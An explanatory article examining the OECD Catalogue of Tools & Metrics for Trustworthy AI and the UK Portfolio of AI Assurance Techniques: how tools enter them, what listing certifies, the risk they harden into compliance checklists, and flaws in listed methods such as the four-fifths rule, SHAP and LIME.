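# Catalogues of AI safety tools and the risk that they become compliance checklists

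## What are these catalogues, and when does one become a checklist?

A catalogue of AI safety tools is a public, maintained list of methods for making artificial intelligence systems safer, fairer or easier to explain. Governments and international organisations publish these lists so that companies and public agencies can find methods that suit them. One of the largest is the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. "Trustworthy" here means in line with the OECD AI Principles, a 2019 set of general commitments on matters like human rights, transparency and safety. A "tool" in this catalogue can be almost anything that helps, including software that detects bias, a written code of conduct or a staff training course. The catalogue also lists metrics,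 which are formulas or procedures that turn a property of an AI system, such as its fairness, into a number.

A company that wants to show it behaved responsibly can point to a tool listed in a catalogue. A buyer who cannot judge the tools can ask for one from the list and check nothing further. If enough people do this, the catalogue starts to work as a checklist that firms must satisfy, and a poor method gains credibility from being listed even though nobody checked whether it deserves any. AI catalogues are only a few years old, so much of the evidence on whether this happens must come from older fields.

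### Assurance, and why the catalogues exist

The listed tools are used for AI assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. AI assurance concerns whether a system meets stated requirements such as safety or fairness. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management.

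The guide's example of a bias audit illustrates the three parts. A company has trained a model to sift job applicants. An outside auditor obtains data and access to the system, measures which applicants the model lets through, and finds that it favours people who live in a certain area. The auditor then evaluates that result, which seems bad because home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. Finally, the auditor takes the findings and recommendations to the developers. The guide lists four questions for such an audit: what "bias" means in this context, what governance the organisation has, which metrics to use, and what result is good enough to deploy. A catalogue can help a lot with choosing metrics, but much less with deciding what result is good enough, which is usually the question people want answered.

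The OECD built its catalogue because auditors and developers had trouble finding methods. The OECD's *From principles to practice* described how, by 2021, policy discussion had moved from drafting principles to carrying them out, but information about tools was sparse, hard to find and detached from the policy debate. People also lacked a common way to compare tools. The catalogue grew out of a framework for comparison in the OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021). Each entry has labels for details such as the tool's purpose, its intended users and the stage of an AI system's life at which it applies.

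The OECD says it created the catalogue because tools are hard to find and it is even harder to know which are the most effective. A searchable list addresses the first problem. The comparison framework does not address the second, and the OECD states that the framework is not designed to assess the quality or completeness of an individual tool. That choice is defensible, since testing hundreds of tools would be slow and expensive, but it only works if people who use the list know that the framework does not assess quality or completeness.

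### Catalogue, framework, standard, certification

Readers new to this area tend to run four things together, and much of the argument turns on keeping them apart.

A catalogue lists options without requiring any of them, so nobody can comply with it or fail it. A firm can only say that it used something from the catalogue.

A voluntary framework goes further and sets out what an organisation ought to achieve, though no law requires most organisations to adopt it. The best-known examples come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but is not a regulator. NIST (2024) describes version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework as a taxonomy of high-level outcomes, and the framework lets each organisation decide how to reach them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), follows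 the same pattern with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising the AI framework, which has a companion Playbook that suggests actions under each function. NIST says the Playbook is not a checklist and tells organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as suit them.

A standard is more formal. The entry for *standard* in Electropedia (2013), an online dictionary of technical terms, gives the usual definition: a document, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body, that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Some standards contain only guidelines. For example, ISO 20400, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidance on sustainable purchasing. *ISO 20400 certification The facts* (2023) explains that certification requires specific provisions in clear, auditable language,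 which a guidance standard lacks. It asks buyers to stop requesting ISO 20400 certificates from suppliers, which suggests that some do, and warns that offers of such certificates have no value.

ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a particular product, service or organisation meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. Accreditation bodies, in turn, check that these certifiers are competent. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

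Even a real certificate may cover less than its holder's customers assume. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, including its planning, leadership and internal reviews. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, points out that conformity with the standard does not certify the safety or security of any deployed system. A company could therefore be correctly certified and still run a dangerous product.

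The OECD catalogue makes the four harder to tell apart because it contains examples of most of them. Its *NIST AI RMF Playbook* entry presents NIST's guidance as one tool among the rest. The catalogue also includes formal standards from the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that keeps a database of them, as Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. Commercial products are in the same list, so a visitor could easily conclude that a consensus standard and a start-up's software have the same standing.

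### How to recognise a checklist

A de facto compliance checklist is a list that no law makes binding but that buyers, auditors, courts or regulators accept as proof that an organisation met a duty. A nearly pure example is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets security requirements for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes the standard but, according to its *About Us* page, does not enforce it. The card brands enforce it, along with the acquiring banks, which handle card payments for shops. The law firm Manatt notes in *PCI DSS and Card Brands* that the requirements are not government regulation, but a business that ignores them risks penalties or losing the ability to take cards.

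Few lists have an enforcer like that, but outsiders can look for other signs that a list has become a checklist. One is that contracts require its use. NIST says that most organisations use its Cybersecurity Framework voluntarily, but that some companies require it of their customers or within their supply chains, and a presidential order made it mandatory for US federal agencies. The equivalent for an AI catalogue would be a tender that accepts only OECD-listed tools. Another sign is how auditors use the list. An auditor who marks each item present or absent is treating it as a checklist, whatever its publisher intended, unlike one who starts from the system's risks and picks methods to suit them. A third sign is legal credit for following the list, such as a safe harbour, which shields a firm from some or all liability if it followed a named framework.

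The remaining sign is that companies use their listings in advertising, which has already happened with the OECD catalogue. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, including a bias audit for compliance with a New York City law, and called them "approved tools". In March 2024 it also issued a press release about its inclusion. The OECD says in its disclaimer that it does not vet or endorse what it lists, so "approved" overstates what a listing means.

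This is weak evidence that an OECD listing impresses buyers, since an advertisement costs little and shows only that the seller expects the listing to impress them. Sellers do have a reason to advertise a listing, because it is a cheap way to stand out in a crowded market where customers struggle to compare products. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and estimates that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down.

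Vendors also turn frameworks into checklists. NIST says its Cybersecurity Framework does not provide a recommended checklist for all organisations, but the compliance company Secureframe offers a *NIST CSF Compliance Checklist*. The consultancy DSE has a *NIST AI RMF Checklist Generator* that tracks progress under each of the framework's four functions. Secureframe tells users that its list is not meant to be prescriptive, and checklists are a good way to avoid forgetting things. They become a problem when somebody else accepts a completed one as evidence that the system is safe.

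### Four separate claims

Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, made an early and detailed criticism of AI catalogues. Both belong to the OECD's own network of AI experts. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, warned that tools for governing AI can create "a false sense of confidence" when nobody evaluates the tools themselves, and argued that organisations hosting collections of tools act as gatekeepers with a duty to check quality. Concerns like theirs bundle together at least four claims:

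1. Readers take listing as endorsement. They infer that a method works because a respected body lists it.
2. Lists become compulsory in practice, even where the publisher says they are voluntary.
3. Organisations game lists. They improve the measured result without improving what the measure is supposed to track.
4. Lists keep weak methods alive. A method stays listed, or stays in required use, after experts have shown it to be poor. The usual word for this is ossification.

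The second claim can hold without the first. For example, a shopkeeper may think PCI DSS is a waste of time and comply anyway. Gaming depends on somebody rewarding the result, so nobody has a reason to cheat on a list that nobody relies on. Evidence for the third claim from an older field therefore applies to AI catalogues only if the first or second claim also holds for them.

The fourth is probably the hardest to establish. Many bad methods survive for years without being on any official list, because they are familiar, free, or built into popular software. A discredited metric's presence in a catalogue therefore doesn't show that listing kept it in use. Evidence for that would be the metric outlasting similar unlisted methods, or people defending it because it was listed.

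The second claim isn't always bad news either. Voluntary frameworks are a form of soft law, meaning norms that carry no legal penalty for ignoring them. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that soft law was never meant to be permanent, and that leaving it in place indefinitely produces years of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability. On that view, a good framework should become binding. The objection to making a catalogue binding is that its publisher chose the contents as options to consider, and these make poor requirements.

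### Why look at security and ESG, and where the comparison breaks

In planning for AI assurance, the UK government has compared it with financial reporting, product safety, quality management and cyber security, all of which developed independent auditors and certifiers. Security is an especially useful comparison because its lists have been in commercial use for decades, and because whether attackers get in is a rough test that doesn't depend on what the audit concluded.

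ESG ratings are a different kind of record, scoring companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as carbon emissions, the treatment of workers and the independence of the board. Commercial agencies such as MSCI and Sustainalytics choose their own indicators and weights, and investors use the scores to compare companies. ESG ratings are therefore useful for studying how much the choice of what to measure affects a score, and how companies behave once a score matters to them.

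Neither security control lists nor ratings closely match a catalogue. A security control list prescribes controls, which are specific safeguards an organisation must have in place, such as encrypting stored card numbers. A rating scores firms, while a catalogue only offers options. PCI DSS also had the backing of card companies that could cut off a shop's income, and the OECD has no such power. The history of PCI DSS can therefore show what happens after a powerful party adopts a list, but it is weak evidence that anyone will adopt the OECD's catalogue. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a better guide to adoption, because NIST has no enforcement powers either.

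ESG ratings differ from these catalogues in who gains first. A rating gives the rated company a direct reason to raise its score, whereas a catalogue entry first benefits whoever sells the listed tool. A company being audited would have to game the catalogue later, when choosing among the listed metrics. In one respect this could be worse than a fixed list, because a firm offered many ways to measure fairness can try several and report the one that makes it look best.

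AI also has no close equivalent to a security breach. A stolen database tends to come to light eventually, but an applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn why, so a weak fairness metric could seem adequate for a long time. People worried about checklists also tend to overlook the possibility that a catalogue will be ignored. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government team, notes that some sustainability certification schemes had little effect because users did not recognise them. An AI catalogue could also be too little known among buyers to have much effect, in which case it would not become a checklist.

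## How does a tool enter the OECD catalogue, and what does listing certify?

The OECD's criteria for adding tools to its catalogue and removing them concern relevance, popularity and upkeep. None requires evidence that a tool works. A listing therefore certifies less than most readers would guess, and what it does certify depends on how the tool entered the catalogue.

### Submission by makers and third parties

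The simplest way to add a tool is through a web form. The OECD's *Contribute your tools and metrics to our catalogue* tells practitioners that the catalogue "can only exist with your contributions" and accepts entries from both a tool's makers and third parties. The form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*, asks for a description of at most 80 words, a note on the tool's background and objectives, and at least one link, which can be to a website, a code repository or a Slack workspace (a group chat). Submitters also choose categories such as type, origin and scope, and state their relation to the tool. The form has no heading for test results, known failures or independent reviews. The Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, reviews each submission before publishing it.

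The Secretariat seems to apply the catalogue's broad definition of a tool generously. In October and November 2026 the OECD added a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, that measures how well language models withstand prompts designed to get around their safeguards. It also added a beginner's program that compares approval rates between groups in a spreadsheet, and an unofficial checklist based on a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Another new entry, from an independent practitioner project, maps obligations under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor expects. It covers 14 obligations so far, some of which are still under review.

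In June the OECD catalogue listed Amazon Nova Premier, a commercial AI model. Amazon evaluated the model under its own safety framework, but it's odd to list a model as an assurance tool when models are what need assurance. Another June entry is a system that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

This breadth does little harm to people looking for ideas, who can skip the weak entries. It becomes a problem if a buyer treats a listing as a minimum standard, because the consortium's benchmark and the beginner's spreadsheet program would both meet it.

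### Automated collection from GitHub

The OECD also searches GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for tools. GitHub users can "star" a project to bookmark it, or "fork" it to make a copy they can modify. The OECD's software retrieves AI-related projects, classifies them, and adds those with enough stars and forks to the catalogue as technical tools. The OECD says most technical tools in the catalogue are popular GitHub projects, so this procedure has probably shaped that part of the list more than the web form has.

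The OECD gives two thresholds on the same page for how popular a project must be, so the actual requirement is unclear. It says a project must be in the 90th percentile for forks and stars within each AI principle when explaining its automated collection, but puts popular projects in the 99th percentile when describing technical tools generally. Out of 1,000 fairness projects, the first rule would admit about 100 and the second about 10. The OECD may have changed the rule and updated only one paragraph, or the higher figure may describe where most of the listed projects fall. The OECD also doesn't explain how it combines forks with stars.

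The cut-off applies within each principle, so "popular" can describe very different levels of use. A project may need a great many stars to reach the top tenth of a thousand. If only twenty projects dealt with energy use, the top two would get in even if hardly anybody used them. This is still a reasonable way to keep neglected subjects in the catalogue.

Popularity is some evidence that a tool works, because a project with many users has had more chances for somebody to find a bug, and people tend to abandon software that doesn't run. But anyone can star a project with one click, without running the code. A popularity rule will also tend to favour tools that are free, easy to install, backed by a well-known company, or old enough to have collected stars. Users are much less likely to notice a misleading fairness score than a crash, particularly if the score is reassuring.

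A little evidence on what popularity tracks comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes work by Jones and colleagues, who graded the documentation of models there from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Stars on assurance tools may behave differently from model downloads. Good documentation also doesn't make a method valid, although it makes one easier for an outsider to check.

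The popularity rule doesn't screen the whole catalogue either, because the developer of a project with three stars can still submit it through the web form. So a reader can't infer from a listing that a tool is even popular, unless the entry gives the numbers.

Some OECD catalogue entries show citation and GitHub star counts, which can be wrong. In February 2026 the entry for SHAP, a widely used method for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, showed 18,717 citations and 11,500 GitHub stars. By May, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed 24,341 stars for SHAP, so the OECD's count was almost certainly out of date. The OECD entry for Beta Shapley, which estimates the value of individual training examples, showed the same 18,717 citations, presumably because of a data error. These are small mistakes, but the citation count appears at the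 top of the entry, where somebody looking for a sign of quality would see it first.

### Metrics, and the closure of Papers with Code

The OECD collected metrics for the catalogue from Papers with Code, a site launched in 2018 that linked machine learning papers to their code and reported results. The OECD retrieved AI papers from the site's database, identified the metrics and use cases in them, and published these in the catalogue. Listing by this route shows only that a metric appeared in a paper, which is a low bar because researchers who propose a metric nearly always present it as an improvement on earlier ones.

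Meta, which ran Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, published by CodeSOTA, which presents itself as a successor, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), the closure destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including historical benchmark tables and links between papers and independent versions of their code. Hugging Face announced that it would continue the initiative on its own platform. A version of the site has since returned at a new address, and Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) describes leaderboards and a way to submit papers there.

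In July 2026, a year after Papers with Code closed, the OECD's description of its methods still presented the site as a working source and named no replacement. The automated supply of new metrics has probably stopped, unless the OECD has changed it without updating the description. Existing entries stayed in the catalogue, which still listed SHAP and many other metrics in November 2025.

People can also propose metrics by hand, through the OECD's *Submit a metric to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*. The form requires a link or a main reference. Its instructions define a metric as the use of a tool for a specific goal, such as fraud prevention, and request an overview of "the use case". This wording seems left over from the form for use cases and could confuse someone trying to submit a formula.

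Khullar explains that the AI Standards Hub sends the OECD only published standards that focus on AI, leaving out drafts and standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity. Experts in the standards bodies have debated these documents before the OECD lists them, but the OECD's own process adds no further scrutiny.

### Who writes the labels

Readers find tools by filtering on labels, some of which ChatGPT assigns. For projects from GitHub, it assigns the AI principle, purpose, life-cycle stage and target users. For metrics from Papers with Code, it assigned fields such as the principle and target sector. The OECD says it reviews the GitHub labels afterwards, but it mentions no review for the metrics and gives no error rate for either.

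Language models are fairly good at sorting descriptions into categories, so using one to categorise tools is a sensible way to save labour. The greater risk is that people will misread the labels. If ChatGPT labels a tool "robustness", the label describes the tool's purpose, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the tool makes systems robust.

Some entries encourage that reading. The OECD entry for Data Shapley, a metric that divides credit for a model's performance among its training examples, has a note headed "Trustworthy AI Relevance". According to the note, the metric "directly supports" data governance and traceability because it shows which data points drive performance. The note cites no test of how reliable the metric's values are and mentions no circumstances in which they mislead.

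### "Vetted" and "not vetted"

The OECD describes its own checking in four places:

- In its account of how it compiles the catalogue, the OECD says the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity".
- On the form for tools, the OECD promises that each submission "will be vetted by the OECD before being published".
- In the disclaimer at the foot of the catalogue's pages, it says the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".
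- In a separate set of disclosures, the OECD says that it and its partners "do not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity" of information from third parties.

The most charitable reading is that staff check that a submission is relevant and reads like a description instead of an advertisement, but nobody vets the tool itself, and the OECD takes no position on whether it works. The newest entries fit this reading. Most of those from October and November 2026 share a plain, uniform style, and several include caveats. The entry for the unofficial security checklist mentions that OWASP has not endorsed it, and the one for a Korean record-keeping product states that the product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance. Sellers rarely write like that, so an editor may well be involved.

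The charitable reading doesn't remove the conflict between the OECD's statements that it vets submissions for accuracy and that it does not independently verify their accuracy. The disclosures also say that the OECD asks contributors to verify their own contributions. If so, "vetting for accuracy" can mean little more than checking that a description is plausible. A vendor can still correctly quote the catalogue's promise of vetting, while the OECD can point to the catalogue's disclaimer.

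User reports could in principle fill the gap, since the catalogue lets people who have tried a tool submit a use case with guidance and a general opinion of it. But the OECD's *Audit-AI (Bias Testing for Generalized Machine Learning Applications)*, an entry for a bias-testing library from pymetrics, has a two-line description, some categories and no use cases. The OECD entry for Holistic AI's governance platform has no use cases either, though two entries can't show how common this is.

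### How an entry stays listed

The OECD runs a review twice a year to encourage organisations to add new tools and update existing entries. Three advisory bodies, representing business, civil society and trade unions, help with this. The OECD says it will remove any entry that nobody updates for two years.

This rule helps clear out dead links and abandoned software, but it doesn't test whether a method is valid. Read literally, it would keep a discredited product as long as the owner kept refreshing its entry. It would also remove a formula whose entry nobody updated, even though a formula may need no changes. One listed metric, for example, compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones, and that arithmetic will be the same in ten years. The OECD's account of the catalogue gives no procedure for removing or flagging an entry because somebody has shown the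 method to be faulty.

### What the catalogue covers

*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of the OECD catalogue, which held 938 tools on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust or quality marks, which are labels that a scheme awards to AI systems or organisations that meet its criteria.

Transparency was the tools' most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools addressed explainability or digital security, and very few addressed environmental sustainability. Educational tools, such as training courses, were the rarest type. The tools focused mainly on the late stages of an AI system's life, when developers test a finished model or monitor it in use, and much less on design and data collection, where a biased dataset would cause harm. Their intended users were mostly data scientists, developers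 and business leaders, and seldom regulators or other policymakers.

Papademas and colleagues worry that auditing finished systems without attention to design could lead to a check-box mentality. The worry is reasonable given where the marks concentrate in their data, but they did not study how any company used a mark. They also conclude that companies use the marks to police themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because knowing that a mark is labelled as intended for developers doesn't tell us who checks whether they complied.

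Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they took the OECD's categories as given and did not recode any entries, and that the catalogue's scope, inclusion criteria and possible selection biases limit their results. They sometimes treat the counts as a measure of where AI developers have put their effort. These limits matter a lot because the counts also reflect what was popular on GitHub, who chose to submit a form, and how ChatGPT labelled the result.

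The shortage of explainability tools may be partly due to how the OECD sorts its entries. It keeps metrics in a separate list, and in November 2025 about half of the first twenty metrics on that list were methods for explaining what a model does, such as SHAP. A count of tools misses these methods, so a company that searched only the tools would conclude that explainability was neglected.

### How a vendor presents a listing

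Holistic AI announced that the OECD had "accepted" five of its products and that these were "approved". It lists them as a governance platform, a bias audit, a broader risk audit, a set of guides for reducing risks, and an open-source software library. Outsiders can inspect the library's code, but the two audits are services whose quality depends on who carries them out and how, which an 80-word description can't convey. In the same announcement, the company calls its bias audit "fully independent and impartial" and does not mention the OECD's disclaimer.

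The company can reasonably say "accepted", though not "approved", when staff review a submission and then publish it. The OECD promises on the form to vet submissions.

In September 2023, the British government added five of Holistic AI's products to its Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. The company supported its announcement of this by pointing out that the OECD had already accepted the same tools. A customer could easily mistake the two listings for independent judgements of quality, though neither publisher claims to have assessed quality.

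### The British Portfolio's entry rules

Each entry in the Portfolio is a case study of how somebody applied a technique in practice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, launched it in June 2023 with techUK, a technology trade association. CDEI's *From principles to practice launching the portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2023) invited organisations in all sectors to send in further examples. They submit these by e-mail, according to *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the guidance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department matches each case study to the principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, such as fairness and accountability. The guidance mentions no popularity threshold or automated collection, and it sets no standard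 of evidence.

The collection is small compared with the OECD's. According to *Document type*, an index page for the government's website, there were 75 Portfolio pages in mid-2026. At least three came from one vendor, FairNow, including a synthetic-data bias audit for New York City's law. Case studies are more informative than short product descriptions because they show what somebody did and in what setting. But they are biased, because a company has little reason to send the government an account of its product failing.

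DSIT is more consistent than the OECD about what a listing means. It says that the Portfolio is meant to show the range of options, and that inclusion is not a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation. Yet the summary on the Portfolio's search page, *AI assurance techniques*, refers to "effective AI assurance techniques" that readers can use. Advai (2024), a British company that tests AI systems, described the Portfolio as "a carefully reviewed selection", though it added a disclaimer.

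DSIT refers readers to the OECD catalogue as a "one-stop-shop", and said in 2023 that the OECD would also list the Portfolio's case studies. A single e-mail to the British government could therefore put a product in both collections.

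## Have weak methods been listed, and did listing protect them?

Entry rules this loose were likely to let in some methods that experts distrust. In 2023 Kaye and Dixon looked for three such methods in tools published by governments and international bodies: the four-fifths rule, an American test for discrimination in hiring, and SHAP and LIME, two techniques for explaining why a model gave a particular output. Researchers had criticised the use of all three on AI systems, and the OECD catalogue included all of them.

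### What the World Privacy Forum counted

Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 tools and related documents, and studied in depth the 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 (just under 39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the disputed methods. Press coverage stated the finding more strongly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes". Andrews wrote in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, that more than a third had "critical flaws".

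But a mention is a weak test, because the seven treated the methods very differently. Singapore's AI Verify, a government testing toolkit, has a plug-in that runs SHAP. A data science handbook from the Inter-American Development Bank has a workbook section on Shapley values, the mathematics behind SHAP. An Indian government policy paper briefly mentions SHAP and LIME. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, named IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit as an example of guidance to consider, and one algorithm in that toolkit builds on the four-fifths rule. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is also one of the seven, although it warned in one document that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias".

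The oddest case is Chile, whose standard terms for public purchases of AI count against it because they mention LIME as a possible explanation tool. Yet under the same terms, agencies must choose the fairness metrics themselves, rather than leave that to the vendor, and evaluate them. Kaye singled out Chile as a good example when she spoke to Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, and explained that the 38% covers tools that mention the methods or suggest using them. So the figure shows that the methods had spread widely among governments, but it can't show that seven governments or institutions gave bad advice.

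The OECD catalogue is the last of the seven tools, and it counts once however many disputed entries it contains. Kaye and Dixon count "at least 12" such entries in their findings and 15 in an appendix, and Andrews also reported 15. The two figures are compatible because 12 entries concern SHAP, LIME or related techniques, and the other three are fairness toolkits: AI Fairness 360, Aequitas from the University of Chicago, and BlackBoxAuditing. Two of the 15 products also had a second entry in the catalogue, so there were at least 17 pages in total.

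Some of the 15 entries shouldn't count. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley use the same mathematics as SHAP, but the OECD lists them as ways of valuing training examples, so objections to SHAP as an explanation of predictions mostly don't apply to them. AI Fairness 360 contains over 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, and the objection concerns only one of the algorithms. SHAP and LIME themselves remain after these exclusions, each listed once as a metric and once as a tool. The search covered only three methods, so it doesn't show how many other weak ones the catalogue contains.

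### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on how employers select staff. To apply it, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure works against that group.

Suppose an employer selects 50% of the men who apply and 41% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82, so the procedure passes. But if 10,000 people of each sex applied, the employer selected 900 fewer women than men, which is roughly thirteen times the gap of about 70 that chance would typically produce.

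If only ten men and ten women apply and the employer selects four men and three women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75, and the procedure fails. One more woman would have brought the ratio to 1. But an employer with only seven places to fill can't pass, because four to three is the closest possible split.

The ratio does not account for how many people applied, as those who use it in American employment law know. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can amount to adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called the rule "a check" that investigators apply at the start of an inquiry. Somebody then looks at the numbers and the job, a step missing from a program that prints "pass" at 0.8.

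An investigator would also ask which groups to compare. An employer might have equal numbers of applicants from four groups and select 50% of white women and of Black men, but only 30% of white men and of Black women. The rates for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants are then all 40%, so the procedure gets a perfect score of 1 on both sex and race. Yet Black women are selected at only 0.6 times the rate of Black men. Kaye and Dixon report that researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

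Outside hiring, the rule has a more basic problem, because it assumes that being selected is good and that groups should be selected at similar rates. Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 4% of one group and 2% of another for a fraud investigation. If the programmer counts "not flagged" as the favourable outcome, the rates are 96% and 98%, and the ratio of 0.98 passes, even though one group is flagged at twice the rate of the other. A perfect medical test for a disease that affects 10% of one group and 5% of another would have a ratio of 0.5 and fail the rule, even though every result was correct.

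The legal meaning of 0.8 also doesn't apply in other countries, because it comes from American enforcement practice and they define discrimination differently. The OECD catalogue itself lists research that found tools for auditing recruitment AI "often inadequate" for ensuring compliance with British equality law. Still, the Monetary Authority of Singapore refers to the four-fifths rule in its method for assessing fairness at financial firms.

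Users of the toolkits may not know that they are applying the rule. Only one of the 18 tools names it directly, and the others that rely on it do so through software. Kaye and Dixon trace AI Fairness 360's "Disparate Impact Remover" and BlackBoxAuditing's repair process to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, who adopted a generalised version of the rule. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged in the same passage that the US Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact, but somebody who installs the software has little reason to read the paper.

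The rule still has some value. It needs only two numbers, the result is easy to understand, and a ratio of 0.4 is a good reason to investigate. Kaye told VentureBeat that the rule is relevant but that people apply it in contexts that have nothing to do with employment.

### How SHAP divides the credit

The Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations* describes SHAP as a method that scores each input feature (a piece of information the model receives, such as a person's income) by how far it pushes a prediction towards or away from the average. In an example Kaye and Dixon use, a model predicts Californian house prices, and for one neighbourhood SHAP gives the age of the houses a score of −0.22 and the residents' income a score of +0.92. Adding the scores for all features to the average prediction gives the model's prediction for that neighbourhood.

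The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1951 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes as each arrives. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, if v(S) is the expected output when the model has only the features in the set S, then

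credit of feature i = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that came before i. The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30, so software usually estimates the credits or takes shortcuts.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose what to replace it with, and that choice can completely change the result.

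Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is x1. The model ignores x2, but in the data x2 always equals x1. Both features have a mean of 0, and for the person in question both equal 1. This person's output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two features have a credit of 1 to divide.

One way to fill in a missing value is to draw it at random from the whole dataset. Knowing x2 then gives no information about x1, and the expected output stays at 0 until x1 is known. In both possible orders, x1 accounts for the entire change, so x1 gets a credit of 1 and x2 gets 0.

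The other way is to draw the missing value only from people who match the features already present. Anybody with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so the expected output jumps to 1 as soon as either feature is added. The first feature added gets all the credit, and each is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

Both answers are correct. The 1 and 0 describe which features the model's formula uses, while the halves describe which features carry the information behind the output. Suppose x1 is a score based on home address and x2 is a record of ethnicity that happens to match it exactly. An auditor who fills gaps the first way sees a zero beside ethnicity and may wrongly conclude that the model treats ethnic groups alike. If the auditor fills them the second way, ethnicity gets a half, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses the ethnicity record.

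Kaye and Dixon mention a related weakness. The person running SHAP decides which features count as players and which are redundant. In the example, deleting x2 as a duplicate gives x1 a credit of 1 under either approach, which hides the disagreement between them.

People also tend to read more about cause and effect into a credit than it shows. Suppose a model scores loan applications only on the amount requested. The average score is 50, and an applicant who asks for £10,000 gets 70. SHAP credits the amount with the whole difference, +20, because it is the only input. The credit would be +20 whether asking for slightly more would raise the score or lower it. An applicant therefore can't use it to work out what to change, and would do better to run a few other amounts through the model.

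### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, which dates from 2016, takes a more experimental approach. The Alan Turing Institute's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* describes the steps. The software makes many altered versions of one case, for example by changing some numbers or removing words from a text, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to those predictions, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation.

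LIME's explanation depends on how far its samples range from the original case. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns over £30,000, and an applicant earns £40,000. If LIME samples only incomes within £5,000 of that, the model approves every version, and LIME reports that income has no effect. If it samples incomes within £20,000, the model refuses some versions, and income becomes the most important feature. Both results are accurate for the range sampled, and the applicant's data doesn't determine which range is right.

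The altered versions are also random, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. Developers can reduce the variation by generating more versions. They can also fix the random numbers so that the software gives the same explanation each time, but this only hides the variation.

Kaye and Dixon argue that LIME and SHAP can mislead because they approximate a complicated model with a simple linear one. This describes LIME well but SHAP less well, since SHAP's credits, if computed exactly, always add up to the actual prediction. The problem with SHAP is more about what the credits mean. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate such explanations, which is a separate problem from honest users getting confused.

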